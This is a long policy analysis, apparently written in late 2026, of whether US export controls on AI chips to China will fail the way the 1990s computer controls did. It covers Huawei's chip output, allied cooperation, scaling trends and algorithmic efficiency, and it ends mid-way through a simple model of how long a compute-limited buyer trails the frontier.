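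The Commerce Department rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will review applications case by case. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products an online shopper sees, is exempt.

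Morrison Foerster's summary puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, or about 5% of the computing power of the 16,000 H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1. If several data centers are linked to work as one, their chips count together. A data center already above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to further American chips.

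Unlike the MTOPS rules, this rule counts separate machines together, but a Chinese company could avoid it by renting smaller numbers of chips from several data centers that are not linked. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips could not exchange results fast enough, but it could run finished models on them.

The rule also requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers diversion unusually likely. Shipments to American companies' own facilities there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Technopolis News, estimates that the new restrictions could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year.

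The Bureau made this change because of evidence that companies were getting around the existing restrictions. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop them from using data centers in third countries to do so. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the government may have trouble punishing companies for what they did before November.

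### What Congress may add

Congress is close to writing some of these restrictions into law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China immediately called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in November, after a scandal involving Huang and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson then said consensus for limits was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

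On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By December 5 Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, so none of the three measures was law:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips of the B200's generation, known as Blackwell, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
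- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to verify where exported chips are.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The Commerce Department already presumes that it should refuse licenses to export Blackwell chips to China, so the first bill would change little initially. It would mainly stop a president from trading those chips away, as happened with the H20 and the H200. Congress had a similar aim in its 1997 act on computer exports.

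The Chip Security Act's tracking requirements are meant to spare officials the trouble that inspectors had in China in the 1990s. One way to track a chip is to have it answer signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

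The government would not have to choose that option. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would also accept "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips in or out beforehand. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on November 30 that specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

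## Do the reasons the computer controls failed apply to AI chips?

James Lewis, one of the negotiators of the Wassenaar Arrangement, expects the AI chip controls to fail much as the MTOPS limits did. In an article for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, he writes that buyers got around those limits by combining slower chips, and that officials had to keep raising the threshold because chips improved quickly. The controls also encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Lewis thinks the United States has even less power to deny technology to its rivals now, because technology has spread around the world for another thirty years.

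His argument depends on how easily buyers can find a substitute. In 1999 anyone could build a 70,000 MTOPS cluster from about 54 ordinary desktop computers. To do the same with AI chips, a Chinese company would need a large supply of slower chips that it could buy without a license, smuggle in or get from a Chinese manufacturer.

### How many chips, and from how many companies?

An AI chip is hard to control by the standards Goodman and colleagues used in 1995. It fits in a shoebox. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000, so a buyer can start with little money. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Manufacturers in 1995 thought their machines became hard to track once there were somewhere between 200 and several thousand of them.

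In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno cite journalists who found that smugglers got $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China early in President Trump's second term. At $40,000 each, that would be about 25,000 chips, which is more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model but less than 1 percent of the 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025.

AI chips have different customers from the computers controlled in the 1990s. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favors strict controls. Officials in the 1990s raised the thresholds partly to avoid licensing servers for hundreds of thousands of ordinary businesses. Few ordinary businesses need their own B300, so officials can leave the AI threshold where it is without restricting ordinary hardware,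 with gaming cards the main exception.

Lewis made the mass-market argument more directly in an earlier CSIS essay, *The End of Export Controls*, writing that chips are hard to restrict because companies make them in the billions. That is true of ordinary processors, but companies make AI accelerators in the millions.

Far fewer companies can supply the most important parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's leading chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50, 33 and 18 percent respectively. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

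In this respect, AI chips today look more like the supercomputers of 1984, which only the United States and Japan made, than like the servers of 1999, which American companies sold through dealers.

### Controls on the tools

India and China built their supercomputers of the 1990s with American processors, which the United States sold by the million. The current rules go further back in the supply chain, restricting finished chips, the memory that goes into them, and the machines that make both.

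Without EUV machines, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment and print the finest patterns in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. It expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one through 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after that.

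Some of the strongest critics of the chip controls support the controls on chipmaking tools. Lewis writes in the CSIS essay that American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on this equipment "have set China back years", and recommends selling China chips but not the means to make them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, takes the same view in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, comparing the tools to a fishing rod and the chips to fish. Lewis's statement about the tools is hard to reconcile with the essay's broader claim that the United States has lost much of its power to deny technology to other countries. If three governments could set China back by years, they still have that power over at least one important technology.

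Lind and Mastanduno are more skeptical. They point out that Chinese companies bought large numbers of DUV machines before America's partners imposed restrictions, and that SMIC has used them to make chips the controls were meant to prevent. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, is building a chipmaking-equipment research center with about 30,000 employees, many of them hired from leading foreign equipment makers.

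### How good are China's own chips?

Epoch AI has published the most detailed comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch uses the chips' TPP to convert each company's output into an equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The figures below are Epoch's estimates for 2026 or are calculated from them.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| TPP | 8,000 | 54,000 |
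| Memory speed (GB per second) | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips produced, all models | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips are much slower, so their total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even under the assumptions in Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei, it would be 6 percent. Huawei compares better on memory speed, which matters most for running finished models. Its chips offer about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's, but less than a third as much arithmetic.

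*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that Huawei's own plans showed its 2026 chip would be less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch offers a likely explanation. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, and each of the chip's two pieces of silicon measured about 665 square millimeters. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC and has reduced each piece to about 400 square millimeters, probably because a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect.

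Memory limits Huawei's output even more than manufacturing does. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects in 2026:

- 750,000 use ordinary memory with a much lower speed;
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier;
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, but Epoch expects the supply to run out in 2026.

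Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has sent customers samples of HBM3E, a recent type. Popa, relaying a Reuters report of October 28, writes that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output is usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources expected limited production to start within two months. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, adds that China is trying to expand its memory production while facing restrictions on essential imported equipment, so the controls on tools affect memory too.

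Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM may even be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without naming a supplier, so it is hard to tell how much of it is Chinese.

Epoch estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese manufacturers could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. By then, slow processors would limit Huawei almost as much as the memory shortage.

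These forecasts depend on company plans, which change quickly. In September 2026 Huawei announced a faster schedule that aims to make its chips seven times as powerful over two generations. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the first of the new chips, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026) took the faster schedule into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

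### Is that enough to replace American chips?

The Institute for Progress comes closest to answering Lewis directly, because it applies the foreign availability test, on which many of the 1990s arguments depended. Under US regulations, the test is met if a country can get a product of comparable quality from a non-American source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. In 2025 the institute found that Huawei's 910C failed on quantity. Huawei had bought more than two million TSMC processors through shell companies, enough for about a million chips, and would struggle to make more after that.

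By that definition, the test still seems to favor the controls. According to Popa's sources, Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory to raise production. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive.

Chinese companies have nonetheless taken over much of their home market. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reports a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects the two Chinese firms to dominate sales of AI servers there. But Chinese firms can lead a market where Nvidia is allowed to sell very little and still leave many customers without enough chips.

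The result also depends on which American chip Huawei has to replace. In 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20s. Huawei's 2026 output would provide more than four times as much arithmetic as that order, measured by TPP, but about a quarter less total memory speed. Huawei can therefore replace much of what the H20 offered, but it falls far short of replacing the Blackwell chips that China cannot buy.

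The institute's answer is incomplete, however. In 1998 GAO also found few foreign suppliers of fast computers, but the thresholds still failed because buyers could get American machines from dealers or link smaller ones. A complete count of China's computing power would have to include every source. Epoch's estimate includes Huawei's smuggled and stockpiled parts, but leaves out chips from other Chinese designers, the Nvidia chips that companies have bought legally, and those they rent abroad.

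A comparison with Nvidia also doesn't measure what China can do with the chips it has. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 55 times the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Lind and Mastanduno argue that a country can compete militarily with technology that is good enough, even if it is not the best. A shortage of millions of chips will not prevent a military task that needs only a few thousand.

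### Can China link weaker chips together?

Huawei plans to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. On paper, about 490 Ascend 950s match the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's B300 racks, and about 32,000 match the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1. Huawei planned to start shipping a system of 8,192 chips, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in the last quarter of 2026. Four of these systems would match those H100s if they worked as efficiently as Nvidia's chips.

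They probably will not, for much the same reason that 1990s clusters struggled with weather forecasts. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all 72 do so at once. Huawei cannot provide such connections for thousands of chips. It links 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in the full system. Neighboring chips have fast connections, but data for a distant chip must cross several shared links, which may be congested. Huawei advertises about 1,000 gigabytes per second for each chip, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly.

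This arrangement suits many recent models, which consist of a large number of "experts", sections that each handle only some of the input. Spreading the experts over many chips reduces the memory each chip needs and the work it does. The chips exchange frequent but very short messages, so the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more than the capacity of each connection. Epoch thinks Huawei could make up part of its disadvantage on these models with good software.

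Huawei's software is still a problem. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. The software could improve quickly now that Chinese companies have a strong reason to fix it.

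Linking chips also costs far more than it did in the 1990s, when Livermore's analysts thought it added 10 to 30 percent to the price of the computers. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 16,000 of them can draw about 11 megawatts before cooling and networking. A university could not assemble such a cluster from office equipment, but a government or a large company can build one, and outsiders can do little about it once the chips are in China. Lind and Mastanduno quote Robert Atkinson of ITIF, who says that using weaker chips takes more money and energy and that "the Chinese are happy to do that". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also called the controls futile because China could use its other advantages to combine chips on a large scale, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026).

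The best reply to Huang and Atkinson is that a buyer who links weaker chips needs more of them. In 1999 that hardly mattered, because buyers could always get more desktop computers. China is short of AI chips of every kind, so each chip Huawei uses to make one cluster larger is unavailable for other clusters.

### Do the controls strengthen Chinese companies?

ITIF's main objection is that American chip designers need worldwide sales to pay for their next products, so a company that loses China has less to spend on research, and a Chinese competitor gains the customers. ITIF cites the $5.5 billion that Nvidia initially expected to lose when the government stopped H20 exports. It also argues that frequent rule changes hurt companies that designed their products to comply. Lewis draws a similar lesson in *H200*, a version of his CEPA article republished during the debate over that chip, and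 advises the United States to "capture the market".

The Institute for Progress answers that Nvidia can sell every chip it can make, so any TSMC capacity it does not use for China can go to American customers. This argument is convincing while chips are scarce. It would be weaker if demand fell, and it does not apply to chips Nvidia has already made specially for China.

ITIF was also too optimistic about Huawei. In 2025 it cited analysts who expected the company's new chips to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the price, but the Ascend 950 of 2026 is only about half as fast as the H100. ITIF also described the H20 as comparable to the H100, which is wrong for training because the H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

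Lewis's examples from other industries support a longer-term version of the argument. After Washington blocked satellite exports to China and put strict conditions on foreign satellites with American parts, European companies developed their own components and advertised products free of American controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. Foreign customers have no comparable alternative to American AI chips yet, but they might if Huawei had chips to spare for export.

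It is harder to show that the controls caused China's push for its own chips. ITIF reports that the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, and added funds of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the decision to sell H200s to China has not changed its effort to replace American technology. Because the push began before the controls and continued after they were relaxed in 2026, the controls are probably not the main cause. They did give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and those customers now help improve Huawei's products.

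William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, thinks both sides of the debate over AI chip controls are mistaken. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), he lists high-performance computers among the cases in which strict controls encouraged others to develop alternatives. He also warns that massive exports would inevitably reach China and Russia. He writes that such leaks made little difference when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, but could make a large difference now.

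### Will the allies follow?

Because so few countries make the essential parts, the United States needs fewer partners than it did under CoCom, but losing even one could seriously weaken the controls. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the partners will keep to them. They describe how the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state-owned firm sold the Soviet Union milling machines that let it build quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier refused such requests, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

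The allies have more to lose from controls on China than they had from controls on the Soviet bloc. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of SK Hynix said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." China also supplies most of several minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and it has restricted exports of them in response to American controls.

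Washington has tried to overcome this reluctance by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology. It has considerable leverage because almost every chip factory in the world uses American tools or software. But similar claims have backfired before. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to ignore the order, and Washington eventually gave way. Krige and Daniels, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, quote a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of "technological imperialism".

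The Netherlands and Japan have so far followed the United States on the most important controls, those on the most advanced chipmaking tools. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". The allies have been slower and less strict with older tools and with servicing, and each delay has given Chinese companies time to stockpile.

Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation to become harder as the controls expand. In October 2023 Washington extended its license requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. More rules mean more license applications and more allied companies with a reason to object, even if, as defenders can argue, officials made many of these additions to close gaps that Chinese buyers were using.

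Galeev and Sastry conclude from the same history that CoCom worked for practical purposes, despite its leaks. They recommend joint enforcement with allies and a system for tracking chips, but warn that enforcement was imperfect even under CoCom's unusually favorable conditions. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also treats delay as the realistic aim. Much of the disagreement with Lind and Mastanduno is therefore about how much a delay is worth.

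### What are the controls for?

Krige and Daniels see strong continuity between the AI chip controls and earlier American policy. By the 1970s, they write, the main goal was to stay at least one generation ahead in technology with military uses. In the 1980s, competition from Japan persuaded officials to treat economic strength as part of national security. The 2022 rules combine both ideas and are meant to restrict China's military and keep American technology as far ahead as possible.

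The two goals require different limits. To deny China a particular weapon, officials could find the minimum computing power it required, as Goodman and colleagues did for the F-22, and drop the control once ordinary hardware provided that much. A policy of staying ahead has no stopping point, because any chip that helps China reduces the lead. Officials can therefore defend almost any threshold, and it is hard to tell whether the policy has succeeded.

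The government has since added other aims, including trade bargaining, which led to its reversals on the H20. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these changes of direction make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* shows that the case for controls depends heavily on how AI is expected to progress. Even a short delay could be very valuable if AI is about to far exceed human abilities, but the lost sales may matter more if progress levels off. AI has shown no sign of leveling off since the article appeared in February 2026, which by this reasoning strengthens the case for controls. The government has not said which outcome it assumed when setting its threshold.

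The AI chip controls continue the aims of the earlier computer controls, but their results may differ. Krige and Daniels thought the 2022 rules would probably open a wide gap between American and Chinese military technology, but they were less sure about the effect on civilian AI or on American companies.

### Can a fixed threshold last?

The B300's TPP is more than 11 times the level at which a chip needs a license for export to China. In the 1990s a gap like that would have led officials to raise the threshold, because businesses everywhere would have been using the faster machines. A fixed threshold for AI chips becomes stricter as American chips improve, which suits a government that wants to stay ahead.

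The pressure to raise the American threshold of 4,800 could come from China instead. Huawei's Ascend 950 is already well above it, at about 8,000. Officials who reasoned as they did in the 1990s would now ask why Nvidia should need a license to sell China a chip that is no faster than Huawei's. Defenders of the controls again answer that China makes too few of these chips, but that argument will weaken as Chinese production grows.

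Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, points out in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* that "advanced" is hard to define in such a fast-moving industry, and he wants thresholds that keep up with it. A rival Asia Society essay, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, objects that his proposals would exempt all but the very best chips and largely restore the pre-2022 situation. It also rejects the claim that the controls have backfired by speeding up China's chip industry.

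Officials have had more trouble defining what to control than setting the numerical limit. Nvidia sold the H800 in China for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it. The HBM restrictions were reported almost six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Gregory Allen of CSIS, quoted by Lind and Mastanduno, says that companies look for loopholes every day while the government updates the controls about once a year.

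### Which causes carry over?

| Cause of the earlier failure | Does it apply to AI chips? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated purpose | Strongly | Officials pursue several aims that call for different limits |
| Allies who would not follow | Partly | Key allies restrict the best tools, but reluctantly and with delays |
| Fixed number in a fast-moving industry | Partly | Companies design around the rules, but few ordinary products exceed the limit |
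| Clusters of weaker parts | Partly | Linking works, but China lacks enough chips to link |
| Mass-market sales | Slightly | Chips are easy to smuggle, but most go to a few large buyers |
| Many suppliers | Not at present | A handful of companies in the US and allied countries make the essential parts |

The order could change, because several of these causes depend on the last one. If Chinese factories began producing good memory and processors in large numbers, Huawei could build bigger clusters, the American threshold would look arbitrary, and allied companies would have less reason to give up sales. Epoch does not expect this before 2030. Even if China's memory chip capacity in 2030 were about 40 percent larger than some analysts expect, and 30 percent of it went to high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, less than Nvidia's output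 in 2026.

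## What would be left of the controls if frontier AI stopped needing scarce chips?

Huawei's shortage of chips helps the United States only while the best AI models need so many of them. Chatham House argues that AI has already outgrown controls based on hardware, because developers can now improve models with better algorithms and designs as well as more computing power. But claims that AI is moving beyond scarce chips often run together three different events:

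- **A plateau in returns.** Developers spend more training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), but the model gets little better.
- **Better efficiency.** Improved algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute.
- **Good-enough chips.** Buyers can do the work on chips they can get without a license.

In 1995, Goodman and colleagues charted the minimum computer speeds that military tasks required, along with the rising speed of computers that governments could not control. Good-enough chips increase the speed available without controls, which breaks the premise that governments can keep the necessary machines from a rival. Better efficiency reduces the speed that tasks require, which breaks the premise that important tasks need a fast computer, one capability at a time. A plateau breaks this second premise more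 slowly, because more demanding tasks stop appearing and uncontrollable computers can eventually become fast enough for all the existing ones.

A plateau would therefore not immediately help a Chinese company. A company with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would still be far behind, but the leaders could no longer use their extra chips to move further ahead.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how easily people confuse these events. Chatham House cites its cheap and capable models as a sign that the controls are failing. The models are good evidence of better efficiency, but they are weak evidence that Chinese chips are good enough, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s. They have no bearing on a plateau.

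### Has more compute stopped paying?

Developers still train each new generation of frontier models, the most capable of their time, with far more compute than the last. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for these models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold overall, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

More people began to doubt the returns from scaling in late 2024, when headlines declared that scaling was dead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm these doubts. GPT-5 followed that summer and used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* gives two reasons. OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training,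 the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data, and it could not yet expand post-training to GPT-4.5's scale.

*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says a Stanford study of AI found in November that scaling was hitting limits. But OpenAI published measurements that month that suggest otherwise. They show how well its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and an internal model, predict computer code they did not see in training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes from them that pretraining, the initial training stage, is still producing gains. Anthropic's chief scientist has shared similar measurements. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says better prediction has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

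Broader tests show the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 points in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year.

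No plateau is visible by late 2026. The evidence that capability is still rising is stronger than the evidence that extra compute is still raising it, because OpenAI's chart plots its results by date, and its newer models also had better data and algorithms. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the gain came from extra chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as the more likely explanation.

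A plateau in pretraining would not necessarily mean a plateau in AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict unseen data about equally well, but they scored 127 and 149 on capability. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Generating those attempts also takes chips, and the Institute for Progress notes that chips like the H20 suit this work.

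Limited chip supply could also stop training compute from growing, regardless of returns. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only about 2.5 a year. If training runs keep growing by a factor of 5 a year, the largest run will need double the share of new chips each year, which companies cannot sustain for long.

### How fast is the compute requirement falling?

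Researchers agree that efficiency is improving quickly, but their estimates differ widely. Epoch AI collected published estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times less compute each year for the same capability. Epoch's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Another Epoch analysis, based on the capabilities index, gave about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a Berkeley institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the highest estimate taken seriously here. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every two months.

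The estimates are rough because researchers have little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a typical method: it groups models of similar capability, picks out later ones that used less compute, and fits a line through them if there are at least three. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a single wrong guess about it can change the slope substantially. Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

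Two other problems matter more for export controls. One is that some of the savings depend on a larger model that somebody else has already trained. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a big one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of its compute. A company that lacks chips can use distillation to follow the leaders with little compute, but not to get ahead of them.

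The other problem is that some improvements only help much at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although that is far larger than any run in the experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique saves only 10 percent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

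A buyer with few chips may therefore gain much less than the headline estimates imply. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or just under 2-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and leading Chinese companies use several hundred thousand times as many, so these smaller gains are much more relevant to a university than to DeepSeek.

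### What can buyers already do without the best chips?

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a small model that LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

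This finding is about running a finished model, which someone else had to train on far more hardware. The RTX 5090 is also above the American threshold, so its export to Chinese buyers is controlled. The larger models do not fit on one card. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would fill the memory of about 32 RTX 5090s. A company or a government laboratory could still afford that many.

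Developers publish the weights of some models, so anyone can download and run them without training anything. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models as a whole lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

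Newer Chinese models have continued to do well. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and one independent index ranked it third in the world, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

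These models needed far less training compute than their American rivals. According to Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 148 on the capabilities index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. At 40 percent efficiency, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 could do K2.5's final training run in about 12 weeks.

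But a short lag does not show that Chinese companies can manage without American chips, since their leading models show signs of having been trained on Nvidia chips. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is better evidence that Chinese chips could be good enough. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes it as having Ascend chips, which Huawei makes, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. On paper, it could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about 24 days. Huawei therefore now has enough raw computing power for a 2025 model, though weaker software and connections would slow the run in practice, and DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends suggests that it might not finish at all.

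According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the Horinger site has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So Chinese chips may already be good enough for last year's frontier, but the next one stays out of reach because American companies keep adding compute.

### How long would a buyer trail?

A simple model shows how the three events interact. Suppose a capability needs 100 times the compute that an uncontrolled buyer has. Better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, and the buyer's own compute doubles each year, about as fast as Huawei's chip output grew between 2025 and 2026. The buyer then closes the gap by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6 a year, and reaches the capability when

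6^t = 100

t = log 100 / log 6 = 2.6 years

If returns to compute have reached a plateau, the frontier stays where it is and the buyer catches up after 2.6 years.

Now suppose that more compute still pays and that the leading companies increase theirs 4 times a year. They benefit from the better algorithms too, so their effective compute grows by 3 × 4 = 12 times a year. At the start, the buyer matches what the leaders could do 1.9 years earlier:

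log 100 / log 12 = 1.9 years

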